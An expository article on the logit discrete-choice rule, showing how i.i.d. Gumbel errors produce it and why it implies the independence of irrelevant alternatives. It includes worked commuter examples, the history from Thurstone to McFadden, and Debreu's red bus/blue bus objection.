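# Logit choice and the independence of irrelevant alternatives: why the Gumbel error assumption matters

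## Choice with random errors

The logit rule predicts choices among a handful of options. It uses the utility of each option (a number for how good the option is to the chooser) to calculate the probability that the chooser takes each one. Economists apply it to commuters picking a way to work and shoppers picking a brand. Game theorists apply it to players who do not always find their best move. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, note that neuroscientists and cognitive psychologists also use it routinely, under the name "softmax function". The rule implies the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), a strong condition requiring that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer.

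A formula for choice probabilities is useful only because the same options do not always lead to the same choice. Even one person's choices can vary. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace the modelling of noisy choice back to experiments in which subjects compared the intensities of two lights or two sounds. Subjects tended to pick the stronger one, but their answers became partly random when the difference was small. Choices also vary across people because their tastes differ. The economist Daniel McFadden, recalling the origins of his work in Access Magazine, describes a population with varied tastes in which everybody pursues their own interest and some take the bus while others go by car. If the cost of one option changes, the people near their tipping point switch and the rest do not. An observer who cannot see people's tastes sees only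 the fraction who take the bus.

### The random utility model

Both kinds of variation fit into the same simple model. Start with a *menu*, a finite set of options from which the chooser takes exactly one. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, calls this a choice set and requires it to be exhaustive, so if some commuters can work from home, then staying at home has to be on the menu. Each option i has a total utility made of two parts:

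Uᵢ = Vᵢ + εᵢ

Vᵢ is the *systematic utility* of option i, the fixed part, which might depend on travel time and the fare. εᵢ is the *error*, the random part. The chooser takes the option with the highest total, Vᵢ + εᵢ. This is a *random utility model*, and the *choice probability* of an option is the probability that its total is the highest.

Suppose the car has a systematic utility of 3 and the bus 2. On a morning when the errors are −0.4 for the car and 0.9 for the bus, the totals are 2.6 and 2.9, and the commuter takes the bus. The commuter does so whenever the bus's error exceeds the car's by more than 1. How often that happens depends on the distribution of the errors.

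Kanazawa's *On Cardinalization of Consumer Utility in Discrete Choice Models* repeats two maxims from Kenneth Train's textbook on the subject: only differences in utility matter, and the scale of utility is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every option's utility doesn't change which option wins, and neither does multiplying all the totals, errors included, by 5. Choice depends on the size of the systematic differences relative to the spread of the errors. A gap of 1 between car and bus decides the choice if the errors rarely exceed 0.1, but has almost no effect if they often reach 20.

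Hess, Daly and Batley (2018) explain in *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation* that the economists who first proposed random utility left the distribution of the errors open. Numerical results require a specific distribution. The usual first assumption is that the errors are *i.i.d.*, short for independent and identically distributed. Independence means that a high error for the bus carries no information about the error for the train. Identical distribution means that all the errors come from the same distribution, so no option is noisier than another and the errors don't systematically favour any option. Both conditions are restrictive, but together they still allow many distributions.

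The logit rule comes from one of them, the *Gumbel distribution*, a right-skewed curve that statisticians know mainly as a limiting distribution for the largest of many random quantities. With i.i.d. Gumbel errors, the probability of choosing option i from menu M is

P(i | M) = exp(λVᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λVⱼ)

where the sum in the denominator runs over every option j in the menu. Each option gets a weight, exp(λVᵢ), and its choice probability is its share of the total weight. Put a train with a systematic utility of 1 alongside the car and the bus, set λ to 1, and the weights are about 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7. The car's probability is then 67%, the bus's 24% and the train's 9%.

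The number λ, called the *precision*, measures how sharply choice responds to differences in utility. At λ = 0 all the weights equal 1, so the commuter chooses uniformly at random. At λ = 3 the car's share in the example rises to 95%. Goeree and colleagues plot the rule for two options at precisions of 0.2 and 2. When one option is better by one unit, it is chosen 55% of the time at λ = 0.2 and 88% of the time at λ = 2. When it is better by five units, the figures are 73% and practically 100%.

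The precision λ is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the errors, which is about 1.28/λ for the Gumbel distribution. As λ grows without limit, the errors shrink to zero and the chooser always takes the best option, as in economics textbooks. The value of λ also depends on the units of utility. If payoffs are restated in cents instead of dollars, the same behaviour corresponds to a λ one hundredth as large. An analyst who has to estimate the systematic utilities from the choices therefore cannot separate λ from the scale of those utilities, and normally sets λ to 1. In a laboratory experiment the payoffs are known amounts of money, so an analyst who takes those amounts as the utilities can estimate λ.

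Goeree and colleagues give two reasons for using exponentials rather than making choice probabilities proportional to the payoffs themselves. The proportional rule breaks down when payoffs are negative, and it reacts to changes that ought not to matter, such as adding a constant to every payoff. With payoffs of 1 and 2, the better option gets two thirds of the choices. Adding 10 to both reduces its share to 12/23, barely more than half, although the difference between the payoffs is unchanged. Under the logit rule, the added constant multiplies every weight by the same factor and cancels.

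### Unobserved taste or mistake

Nothing in the formula settles what the error *is*, and the people who use it have had two rather different things in mind.

For McFadden, the error represents what the analyst cannot observe. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) explains that earlier psychological models treated individual choice as intrinsically probabilistic, whereas McFadden treats it as deterministic and attributes the randomness to the analyst's lack of information. For example, two commuters with the same income and distance from the station may look identical in the data even though one of them hates crowds. The choice probability is then a population share, the fraction of people with these observed characteristics who take the train.

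McFadden tested this approach by forecasting ridership on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) while it was under construction. In 1972 and 1973 his team surveyed travellers around San Francisco and used models of individual choice to make the forecast. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's was 6.3%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. He has since said that his forecast was to some extent right for the wrong reasons, because the models overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would go on using buses. The close match is good evidence that modelling individual choices worked better than the official method, but it is much weaker evidence for the model's details and hardly bears on the shape of the error distribution.

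On the other reading, the error is a mistake by the chooser. The systematic utility is what the option is really worth to them, but they misperceive it, miscalculate, or lose attention. This reading fits the case of one person choosing repeatedly from the same menu, which is how the economists H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak first understood random utility. McFadden later argued that this case is formally equivalent to a random draw from a large population, because the probability that one person picks the bus in repeated trials can also be the probability that a randomly drawn person picks it. Researchers often cannot use data to tell the two readings apart either. Hess and colleagues observe that a traveller's perception error may be impossible to distinguish from an analyst's measurement error.

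The distinction still matters because if errors are mistakes, some people in the data have chosen an option that is worse by their own standards, whereas if errors are unobserved tastes, nobody has. It also affects how plausible it is that errors are independent across options. An unobserved dislike of crowds makes both the bus and the train less attractive, so their errors should be correlated. Someone who adds up the bus fare wrongly need not make a similar mistake about the train. Independence is therefore easier to defend if errors are mistakes, although people can also misjudge a feature that several options share.

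Game theorists usually introduce noisy play as the result of mistakes. Setting the payoffs in money removes many of the hidden attributes that make commuters differ, so error is a natural explanation when a player picks the action with the lower expected payoff. More importantly, players can anticipate each other's errors. Goeree and colleagues begin by remarking that people in athletics, business and politics may adjust their behaviour in anticipation of their own and other people's mistakes.

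The centipede game shows how a fairly small amount of noise in one player's choices can change the other's best move. Player A can take $4, leaving $1 for player B, or pass. If A passes, B can take $8, leaving $2 for A, or pass in turn, and so on. When both players know the number of rounds and neither ever errs, reasoning back from the last round leads A to take the $4 immediately. In laboratory experiments, players do this on fewer than 10% of first moves. If each pass doubles both amounts, A can take $16 at the next turn, so A gains on average by passing if B's chance of passing exceeds one in seven. Quantal response equilibrium (QRE), the standard model of noisy play, assumes that players anticipate each other's errors in this way.

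Apparent errors may not be mistakes. B might pass out of generosity, a taste that the experimenter failed to observe. Goeree and colleagues say that economic applications more commonly attribute the noise to unobserved variables. They also note that some quantal response equilibria can be interpreted as cases where nobody errs and each player privately knows a random addition to their own payoffs. Under both interpretations, deviations that give up more payoff are rarer than those that give up less.

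### From Thurstone to McFadden

The random-error model of choice predates its connection to the logit rule. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that each object a subject compares produces a fluctuating internal response, equal to a fixed scale value plus a random term, and that the subject picks the object with the largest response. In the version that became standard, which he called Case V, the random terms are i.i.d. and normal. Yellott (1977) recounts in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that Thurstone adopted the normal distribution only tentatively. He suggested trying triangular and other distributions, and kept the normal because the resulting scale values agreed closely with his data.

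*Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), by the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce, starts from an axiom about the choice probabilities themselves rather than from errors or internal responses. The axiom amounts to IIA. Luce derived from it that every option has a positive weight and that choice probabilities are proportional to these weights. Writing the weights as exponentials of utility gives the logit rule.

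Luce noticed that the two theories, though they look unrelated, make almost the same predictions for choices between two objects, and he knew why. With two options, only the difference between the errors matters. Under Luce's axiom this difference follows the logistic distribution, whose curve stays within about one percentage point of the normal one when their scales are matched. It remained to find a distribution for the individual errors that would produce logistic differences, and to learn whether it would also reproduce the axiom on larger menus. Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley found that the Gumbel distribution does both, and Luce and Patrick Suppes reported their result in 1965. Yellott remarks that if Thurstone had picked this distribution in 1927, he would in effect have discovered Luce's axiom. Thurstone was unlikely to pick it, because the Gumbel only began to attract statisticians'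 attention in 1928.

McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, circulated as a working paper in 1972 and published in 1974, turned these ideas into a tool for economists. Logit models for several options already existed, but according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, deriving such a model from an economic theory of how a population chooses was entirely new. McFadden also tied systematic utility to things an analyst can measure, such as travel times and costs, so that analysts could use choice data to estimate how much weight people give to each. Anyone with survey data and a computer could now estimate the model and use it to predict choices involving options that nobody had yet been offered.

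Theorists adopted the Gumbel distribution late, and they did so because it reproduced a formula they already had, not because anyone had observed that human errors follow it. The assumption is fairly harmless for choices between two options, since normal errors give nearly the same probabilities. It is less clearly harmless when the menu is larger or changes, or when other players respond to the choices. In those cases, we need to distinguish the conclusions that follow from noisy choice alone from those that depend on the distribution assumed for the noise.

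## How Gumbel errors produce the logit rule

### The Gumbel distribution

A standard Gumbel error is at or below x with probability

F(x) = exp(−exp(−x))

For large positive x, exp(−x) is close to 0 and F(x) is close to 1. As x becomes more negative, exp(−x) grows fast and F(x) falls quickly towards 0. The tails are therefore very unequal, with errors above 3 occurring about 5% of the time and errors below −3 in about two of every billion draws. The density, exp(−x)·exp(−exp(−x)), peaks at 0, but the long right tail pulls the median up to 0.37 and the mean to 0.58. The variance is π²/6, or about 1.64.

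Carson, Sun and Sun (2024), in *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components*, illustrate the skew with a shopper trying on running shoes. Brand and price determine the systematic utility, and the error is how well the pair fits. With Gumbel errors, a pair occasionally fits wonderfully and almost never fits terribly. They describe such errors as more likely to raise an option's utility than to lower it. This is true relative to the peak of the density, which 63% of errors exceed, but only 43% exceed the mean. Adding the same constant to every error changes the share that are positive without changing any choice, so choices depend on the long right tail rather than on that share.

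The distribution is named after Emil Gumbel (1891–1966), a German-born statistician who had to leave Germany because of his pacifist and socialist views. UCAR's *Statistics of Weather and Climate Extremes* describes him as a pioneer in applying extreme value theory to climate and hydrology. A river's highest level in a year, for example, is the largest of many random quantities, and the Gumbel distribution often describes such maxima well.

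The online probability text Random Services has a short proof for the exponential distribution. If n independent waiting times are exponential with mean 1, each is at most t with probability 1 − exp(−t). The longest is then at most ln n + x with probability (1 − exp(−x)/n)ⁿ, which tends to the Gumbel distribution function, exp(−exp(−x)), as n grows. At n = 100, the longest wait is below ln 100, about 4.6, with probability 36.6%, close to the Gumbel value of 36.8%. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) also covers normal and lognormal samples, whose maxima approach the Gumbel distribution after suitable rescaling.

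Gallo (2009), in *An equilibrium approach to modelling social interaction*, compares this to the central limit theorem, which gives the normal distribution the same role for averages. The comparison does little to justify Gumbel errors in utility, because an unobserved taste looks more like the sum of many small influences than like the largest of them, which would suggest a normal distribution. One can construct cases that favour the Gumbel, for example if "the bus" stands for the best of many departures, but Gallo says modellers chose the distribution mainly for analytical convenience.

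### Deriving the rule from one option's error

Subtracting 1 from each systematic utility in the earlier example does not change any choice. It leaves the train with 0, the bus with 1 and the car with 2. λ is still 1.

Suppose the car's error is 0.5, for a total of 2.5. The bus has a lower total than the car if its error is below 1.5, which has probability exp(−exp(−1.5)), or 80%. The train has a lower total if its error is below 2.5, which has probability 92%. The errors are independent, so both totals are lower with probability 0.80 × 0.92, about 74%. If the car's error is −1 instead, the same calculation gives 25%. The car's choice probability is the average of these probabilities over all possible values of the car's error, weighted by how likely each value is.

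Mukoyama (2019), in *Discrete Choice with Random Utility*, works through the calculation line by line for any menu. Fix option i's error at x. A rival j falls short when εⱼ is below x + Vᵢ − Vⱼ, and the probability of that is

exp(−exp(−(x + Vᵢ − Vⱼ))) = exp(−exp(−x)·exp(Vⱼ − Vᵢ))

Independence allows us to multiply these probabilities across rivals. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so all the rivals fall short with probability

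exp(−exp(−x)·Σ exp(Vⱼ − Vᵢ)), summing over the rivals only.

Now weight this by the density of option i's own error, exp(−x)·exp(−exp(−x)), and integrate over x. The second factor of the density has the same form as the rivals' factors. It is the term that the sum lacked, the one for j = i, because exp(Vᵢ − Vᵢ) = 1. Write S for the completed sum of exp(Vⱼ − Vᵢ) over every option in the menu. Then

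P(i | M) = ∫ exp(−x)·exp(−S·exp(−x)) dx, with x running from −∞ to ∞.

The substitution y = exp(−x), which *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026) uses in its compact version of the proof, turns this into the integral of exp(−Sy) over positive y. That integral equals 1/S. Multiplying top and bottom by exp(Vᵢ) gives the logit rule:

P(i | M) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

In the example the weights are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which add up to 11.11. The shares are 9.0% for the train, 24.5% for the bus and 66.5% for the car, the same as before the subtraction.

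A reader can check these figures in a spreadsheet by drawing three standard Gumbel errors, adding 0 to the first, 1 to the second and 2 to the third, noting which total is largest, and repeating this a few thousand times. If U is a random number between 0 and 1, then −ln(−ln U) is a standard Gumbel error. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2021) surveys the use of this procedure in machine learning, where programmers add Gumbel noise to a list of scores to make random draws with logit probabilities.

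Any other precision λ reduces to the case λ = 1 when every total is multiplied by λ. This does not change which option has the highest total, but it turns the errors into standard Gumbel errors and each Vᵢ into λVᵢ.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences writes the integral for any joint distribution of the errors, but with normal errors on larger menus it has no closed solution. The Gumbel integral is easy to solve because every rival contributes a multiple of exp(−x), and the multiples add up. This requires the errors to have a common scale. If the bus's errors were twice as spread out as the others, its factor would contain exp(−x/2) and the terms would no longer collect into S. Huijben and colleagues note that the choice probabilities have no analytical expression when each option has its own scale.

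### All rivals as one rival

The second proof starts from the distribution of the highest total among several options. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* gives the full proof.

The total utility of option j, Vⱼ + εⱼ, is at most t with probability exp(−exp(Vⱼ)·exp(−t)). This is the standard Gumbel curve moved to the right by Vⱼ, a Gumbel distribution with *location* Vⱼ. The best of several totals is at most t only if every one of them is, so with independent errors we multiply again:

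exp(−[Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)]·exp(−t))

The maximum utility also has a Gumbel distribution, with location ln Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ). In general, the maximum of independent Gumbel variables with a common scale is Gumbel with that scale. *A\* Sampling* (Maddison, Tarlow and Minka, 2014) uses the standard name for this property, max-stability. The normal distribution lacks it, because the larger of two independent normal variables with the same distribution has a skewed distribution.

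So the bus and the train together are exactly equivalent to one alternative to the car, with a systematic utility of ln(exp(1) + exp(0)), about 1.31, and a single Gumbel error. This reduces the three-way choice to a two-way choice in which the only random term is the difference between two independent Gumbel errors.

To find the distribution of the difference, note that if X is an exponential waiting time with mean 1, then −ln X is a standard Gumbel error. Write the rival's error as −ln X₂ and the car's as −ln X₁. The rival's error exceeds the car's by at most d whenever X₂ is at least exp(−d)·X₁. For a given value s of X₁ this has probability exp(−exp(−d)·s), and averaging over s gives

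1 / (1 + exp(−d))

This is the cumulative probability of the *logistic distribution*. The car leads its combined rival by 2 − 1.31 = 0.69, so the formula gives 66.5%, as before. For any menu, setting d = Vᵢ − ln Σ exp(Vⱼ), where the sum is over i's rivals, gives the logit rule.

Logit choice can also be pictured as a race between waiting times. Huijben and colleagues imagine a poster session where on average eight students and two professors arrive per hour, independently and at random. The first person to arrive is a student with probability 8/10. In logit choice, if we convert each total utility U into a waiting time exp(−U), the highest total becomes the shortest wait, and option j arrives at the rate exp(Vⱼ). The car's rate is 7.39 out of a combined 11.11. Independent arrival rates add up, so any group of rivals can be treated as a single rival, and cancelling the train leaves the odds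 between car and bus at 7.39 to 2.72.

### Gumbel errors, logistic differences

In the logit model, each option's error is Gumbel, and the difference between two errors is logistic. The difference is symmetric because the two errors have the same skew, which cancels when we subtract one from the other. Its variance is π²/3, twice that of a single error. Many people think the errors themselves are logistic because of the name "logit" and the logistic formula. Models with two options add to the confusion, because analysts often write them with a single logistic error added to the difference in utility. Giving each option its own independent logistic error produces a different model, since the difference between two logistic variables is not logistic.

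With three or more options, each difference between two errors is logistic, but the differences are not independent, so we cannot multiply pairwise probabilities to get choice probabilities. The car beats the bus in a two-way choice with probability 73% and the train with probability 88%. Multiplying the two gives 64%, below the correct 66.5%. Both comparisons involve the car's error, and a car that has beaten the bus probably had a high error, which makes it more likely to beat the train too. Multiplying this way for all three options gives probabilities that add up to only 87%. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) derives the joint distribution of the differences relative to one reference option, which reduces to the logistic when there is only one difference.

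McFadden's *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) and Heckman's *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) call the error distribution "Weibull", but their formulas are for the Gumbel. Today "Weibull" usually means a distribution of positive quantities, and minus the logarithm of a Weibull variable has a Gumbel distribution. The signs are also worth checking when copying the Gumbel formula, because the Academy and TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model* both omit the outer minus sign from the cumulative probability of a single error, which would make it greater than 1.

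### The log-sum

The location of the best total has a use beyond the proof. It is the *log-sum* of the menu, and for any precision it equals

(1/λ)·ln Σⱼ exp(λVⱼ)

For the car, bus and train at λ = 1, the log-sum is ln 11.11, or about 2.41. The highest total of utility plus error averages 0.58 more than this, only because standard Gumbel errors have a mean of 0.58. Mukoyama shifts the errors to have a mean of zero and proves that the log-sum then exactly equals the expected utility of the chosen option, including its error.

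The log-sum therefore measures what a menu is worth, on average, to someone who will learn the errors and then take the best option. It exceeds the car's 2 by 0.41 because the bus or the train is better on some mornings. Removing the train would lower the log-sum to 2.31, a loss of about 0.09, and removing the car instead would lower it to 1.31.

All this assumes that the errors are real tastes. If they are mistakes, the commuter gets only the systematic utility of whatever they end up taking, which averages 0.245 × 1 + 0.665 × 2, or about 1.58, well below the 2 they would get by always driving. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* calculates welfare this way, leaving the choice error out of the reward. Whether a longer menu is better can also depend on the interpretation. Adding the train to the car and the bus raises the log-sum from 2.31 to 2.41, but it lowers the average systematic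 utility from 1.73 to 1.58, because some people now take the train by mistake. The choice probabilities are the same under both interpretations, so an analyst who uses the log-sum to value a new railway line has to assume that the errors are tastes.

Gumbel errors also imply that an option's average total utility, on the occasions when it is chosen, is the same for every option. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) gives the formula for this average, which is 2.98 in the example. Among people who take the train, the error averages 2.98, while among drivers it averages only 0.98. Few people like the train enough to choose it, but those who do are as well off on average as the drivers. Maddison and colleagues prove the stronger result that the total utility of the chosen option is statistically independent of which option is chosen. In the poster session,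 likewise, knowing when the first person arrives doesn't help predict whether that person is a student or a professor. This is a strong assumption about real commuters, and it comes from the shape of the error distribution, not from any evidence about their satisfaction.

The precision λ is the reciprocal of the errors' scale, so dividing standard Gumbel errors by λ gives errors with precision λ. Notation varies across sources. Mukoyama's σ is 1/λ, Bierlaire's μ is λ, and Huijben and colleagues treat the scale of the noise as a "temperature", which is high when precision is low. The table keeps the systematic utilities at 0, 1 and 2 and changes only the spread of the errors. Its log-sums are for errors with mean zero, so they are also the expected utilities if the errors represent tastes.

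| λ | Standard deviation of errors | Train | Bus | Car | Log-sum | Average systematic utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.57 | 18.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% | 3.36 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% | 2.41 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% | 2.07 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 0.26 | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 99.3% | 2.00 | 1.99 |

Larger errors raise the log-sum and lower the average systematic utility. If the errors are tastes, more variation makes it more likely that some option suits the commuter unusually well, but if they are mistakes, it leads to more bad choices. As λ grows, both measures approach 2, the utility of the best option, so it no longer matters whether the errors are tastes or mistakes. Mukoyama adds that, in this limit, options tied for best are chosen with equal probability. As λ falls towards 0, choice becomes uniform, the average systematic utility approaches 1, and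 the log-sum grows without bound.

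## What the independence of irrelevant alternatives says

In most of the examples so far, the commuter has faced the same menu of car, bus and train. IIA restricts how the choice probabilities can change when the menu does. For any two options i and j, and any two menus M and N that both contain them, it requires

P(i | M) / P(j | M) = P(i | N) / P(j | N)

This ratio is the *odds* of i against j. Heckman (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, states the condition separately for each set of observed personal characteristics. Rich and poor commuters can therefore have different odds, as long as neither group's odds depend on the menu.

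The logit rule satisfies IIA because the probabilities of any two options have the same denominator, which cancels when we divide one by the other. Their ratio is exp(λ(Vᵢ − Vⱼ)), which doesn't depend on any third option. With systematic utilities of 2 for the car, 1 for the bus and 0 for the train, and λ = 1, the car's odds against the bus are 2.72 whether or not the train runs. The probabilities of choosing the car and the bus are 66.5% and 24.5% with the train, and 73.1% and 26.9% without it. IIA holds across menus only if λ and the systematic utilities stay the same. If a longer menu made people choose more carelessly, λ would fall and the odds would move towards even, although the logit rule would still describe each menu on its own.

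Luce first wrote the condition as a product. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, give his Choice Axiom in this form, which is equivalent to constant odds. If B is a smaller menu inside A, the probability of choosing an option in B from A is

P(i | A) = P(i | B) × P(B | A)

where P(B | A) is the probability that the choice from A falls somewhere in B. In the example, the commuter takes the car or the bus with probability 91.0%, and takes the car with probability 73.1% when those are the only two options. Multiplying gives 66.5%, the car's probability on the full menu.

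This is the ordinary formula for conditional probability. It implies that if the train stops running, its passengers will divide between car and bus in the same proportions as everyone else. That is a strong claim, since people who like the train might prefer the bus.

### Why constant odds lead back to logit

If every option has a positive probability in every menu, the logit rule is the only rule that satisfies IIA. The proof is short. Pick any option r as a benchmark and define the weight of each option i as its odds against r when nothing else is available:

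w(i) = P(i | {i, r}) / P(r | {i, r}), with w(r) = 1

Now take any menu M, and add r to it if it isn't already there. By IIA, the odds of i against r in this enlarged menu are still w(i), and those of j against r are still w(j). The odds of i against j are therefore w(i)/w(j). Removing r again can't change them, so in M itself

P(j | M) = P(i | M) × w(j)/w(i)

Add this up over every j in M. The left side is 1, because the commuter takes exactly one option, and rearranging gives

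P(i | M) = w(i) / Σⱼ w(j)

Setting Vᵢ = (1/λ)·ln w(i) gives the logit rule. With the train as the benchmark, the weights are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Using the bus instead divides each weight by 2.72, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Heckman's version of the proof adds the assumption that the choice of benchmark doesn't matter, but this already follows from IIA.

The proof assumes nothing about errors or utility, so anyone whose odds are constant across menus will look like a logit chooser, however they actually decide. But it needs a rich enough collection of menus, and Alós-Ferrer and Mihm point out that actual datasets typically contain neither all menus nor all pairs. Suppose we observe choices only from pairs, and people favour the car over the bus by 2 to 1, the bus over the train by 2 to 1, and the train over the car by 2 to 1. No pair of options appears in more than one menu, so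 the data cannot violate IIA. Yet no set of weights fits them, because the car's weight would have to be both four times the train's and half the train's. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm work out what the ratio form requires for an arbitrary collection of menus.

Choice data on pairs of options can fit the ratio form perfectly without confirming IIA. Blavatskyy (2024), in *Debreu's choice model*, constructs a rule that matches Luce's formula for every pair but departs from it once there are three options.

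### Where a new option gets its share

Under IIA, a new option k reduces the probability of every existing option by the same percentage:

P(i | M with k) = P(i | M) × (1 − P(k | M with k))

*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) derives this from the weights. Each existing option loses a fraction of its share equal to the new option's share.

Suppose the city adds an express bus with a systematic utility of 1, the same as the ordinary bus. Under logit, it attracts 19.7% of commuters, and every other option keeps 80.3% of its previous share. The car falls from 66.5% to 53.4%, the ordinary bus from 24.5% to 19.7%, and the train from 9.0% to 7.2%. Two thirds of the express passengers are former drivers because two thirds of all commuters used to drive. If most of them actually came from the ordinary bus, a planner relying on logit would badly overestimate how much traffic the new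 service takes off the roads.

The same goes for an improvement to an existing option, since we can treat the improved bus as a new option that replaces the old one. Say a bus lane raises the systematic utility of the ordinary bus from 1 to 2 on the original menu. Its share rises from 24.5% to 46.8%, and the car and the train each lose 30% of their share. A small rise in Vₖ reduces every rival's probability at the same proportional rate, λP(k | M), however similar the rival is to k.

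This rigidity also means that the analyst needs very little information to make a forecast. Betancourt shows how the probabilities on a full menu determine those on every smaller menu, which also lets analysts pool observations of people who faced different menus. To add a new option, the analyst needs only its odds against one existing option, since its odds against the rest can be calculated from the odds already known. McFadden's method of estimating weights for measurable characteristics can be used to predict those first odds before the option exists.

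### Other conditions with the same name

In a well-known joke, a diner orders apple pie rather than blueberry, hears that there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry. For someone who chooses without noise, a consistency condition rules out this switch. An option they choose from a large menu must also be their choice from any smaller menu that contains it. Economists call this condition, in a version that also allows for ties, the weak axiom of revealed preference. It is often called IIA as well.

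Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that Luce's Choice Axiom implies this consistency for the set of options that have a positive probability of being chosen. They find that when some options can have zero probability, a chooser who satisfies the axiom behaves as if they first identified the best options and then broke ties among them with a logit formula. Under logit itself, every option has a positive probability, so this consistency holds trivially. A more informative property of logit is that the most likely choice from a large menu is also the most likely choice from any smaller menu that contains it.

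Consistency does not imply Luce's condition. Suppose a commuter takes the car or the bus with probability 1/2 each, and adding a train changes the probabilities to 1/2 for the car and 1/4 each for the bus and the train. Every available option has a positive probability before and after the change, so the set of possible choices is consistent, but the car's odds against the bus double, which violates Luce's condition.

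John Nash's theory of bargaining uses a similar condition. If two people would agree to split $100 evenly, they should still do so after someone forbids a few of the lopsided splits. For a rule that selects a single outcome with certainty, Luce's product formula is equivalent to this condition. When several outcomes have positive probability, Nash's condition doesn't apply, so it neither implies constant odds nor follows from them.

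Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns methods of combining many people's rankings into one ranking for society. His independence condition requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two. It applies when the menu stays fixed and people's rankings change. Suppose five voters each give 2 points to their favourite, 1 to their second choice and 0 to their last. Three rank car, bus, train, and the other two rank bus, train, car. The bus beats the car by 7 points to 6. If the two bus supporters move the train to the bottom of their lists, the car wins by 8 to 7. Arrow's condition forbids this reversal because nobody has changed their mind about car versus bus. The condition neither implies Luce's nor follows from it, because Luce's restricts one chooser's probabilities across menus and doesn't involve combining rankings.

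Luce added to the confusion by describing his axiom as a natural probabilistic formulation of Arrow's principle. This description is misleading if it refers to social rankings, but fair if it refers to the consistency condition for deterministic choice, which Arrow also studied. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues establish the link between that condition and Luce's axiom.

*Regularity* is easy to mistake for IIA, but it requires only that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. Luce's condition implies regularity, since under proportional substitution every existing option loses share. Regularity does not imply Luce's condition. In the example where the train takes half of the bus's share and none of the car's, no existing option's probability rises, but the odds between bus and car change. Every random utility model with fixed utilities satisfies regularity,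 because an option with the highest total utility on a long menu also has the highest on any shorter menu that includes it. If adding an option raises the probability of an existing one, that is evidence against the whole class of models, whereas a change in the odds may count only against logit. *Odds supermodularity and the Luce rule* (2021) identifies a stronger version of regularity that, together with positive probabilities, is equivalent to Luce's formula.

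### Debreu's objection

The economist Gérard Debreu reviewed Luce's book in 1960 and argued that IIA gives the wrong answer when two options are nearly the same. According to Blavatskyy, Debreu's example was a choice between a Debussy quartet, Beethoven's eighth symphony, and the same symphony with a different conductor. Suppose a listener picks the Debussy over either version of the Beethoven with probability 3/5 and doesn't care who conducts. The weights are then 3, 2 and 2, so adding the second conductor lowers the probability of the Debussy from 3/5 to 3/7 and raises the probability of the Beethoven from 2/5 to 4/7.

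Most people now know the objection as the red bus/blue bus problem, which Heckman credits to McFadden. Suppose a car and a blue bus are equally good, so each has probability 1/2. A red bus then becomes available that differs from the blue one only in colour. Commuters don't care about colour, so the two buses must have equal probabilities. IIA keeps the car's odds against the blue bus at 1 to 1, so all three options must have probability 1/3. Adding the duplicate bus therefore reduces the car's probability from 1/2 to 1/3.

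The objection also assumes that the red bus gives nobody a reason to stop driving. A commuter who prefers the car to the blue bus should prefer it to a red bus that differs only in colour. The car's choice probability then stays at 1/2 and each bus gets 1/4, so the odds of choosing the car over the blue bus change from 1:1 to 2:1. If we accept that colour is irrelevant, we have to give up either IIA or the assumption that drivers keep driving.

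Logit goes wrong here because it assumes independent errors. It gives the red bus its own error, as though people who had rejected the blue bus might prefer the same bus in red. The model therefore predicts that a third of the drivers will switch to the red bus. With ten buses in different colours, the car's predicted share falls to 1/11. Adding the red bus also raises the log-sum from ln 2 to ln 3, so a cost-benefit analysis based on it would count the new colour as a real gain to commuters.

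When three options have the same systematic utility and their errors are i.i.d. with any continuous distribution, each has a 1/3 chance of having the highest utility. The 1/3 therefore does not depend on the Gumbel assumption, and independent normal errors of equal variance would give the same answer.

Betancourt notes that the logit answer would be reasonable if the additional bus reduced waiting times or opened up more seats, but then the bus would not be a mere duplicate. The premise that drivers keep driving is much more plausible if errors are tastes than if they are mistakes. Someone who taps one of three buttons in a travel app without looking will end up on a bus two times out of three, whatever the colours, so 1/3 is the correct probability of driving for that person. The objection is therefore strongest under McFadden's own interpretation, in which errors are tastes.

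### What it costs to answer Debreu

The simplest reply, counting duplicates as one option, works for exact duplicates, but real options rarely are. The analyst lists "bus" once, gets 1/2 for the car and 1/2 for the bus, and divides the bus passengers equally between the colours. If the red bus is better than the blue one by 0.01 units of utility at λ = 1, counting the buses separately puts the car's share at 33.2%, while merging them leaves it near 50%. Such a small difference between the buses can't justify that jump, and the logit rule doesn't provide for anything in between.

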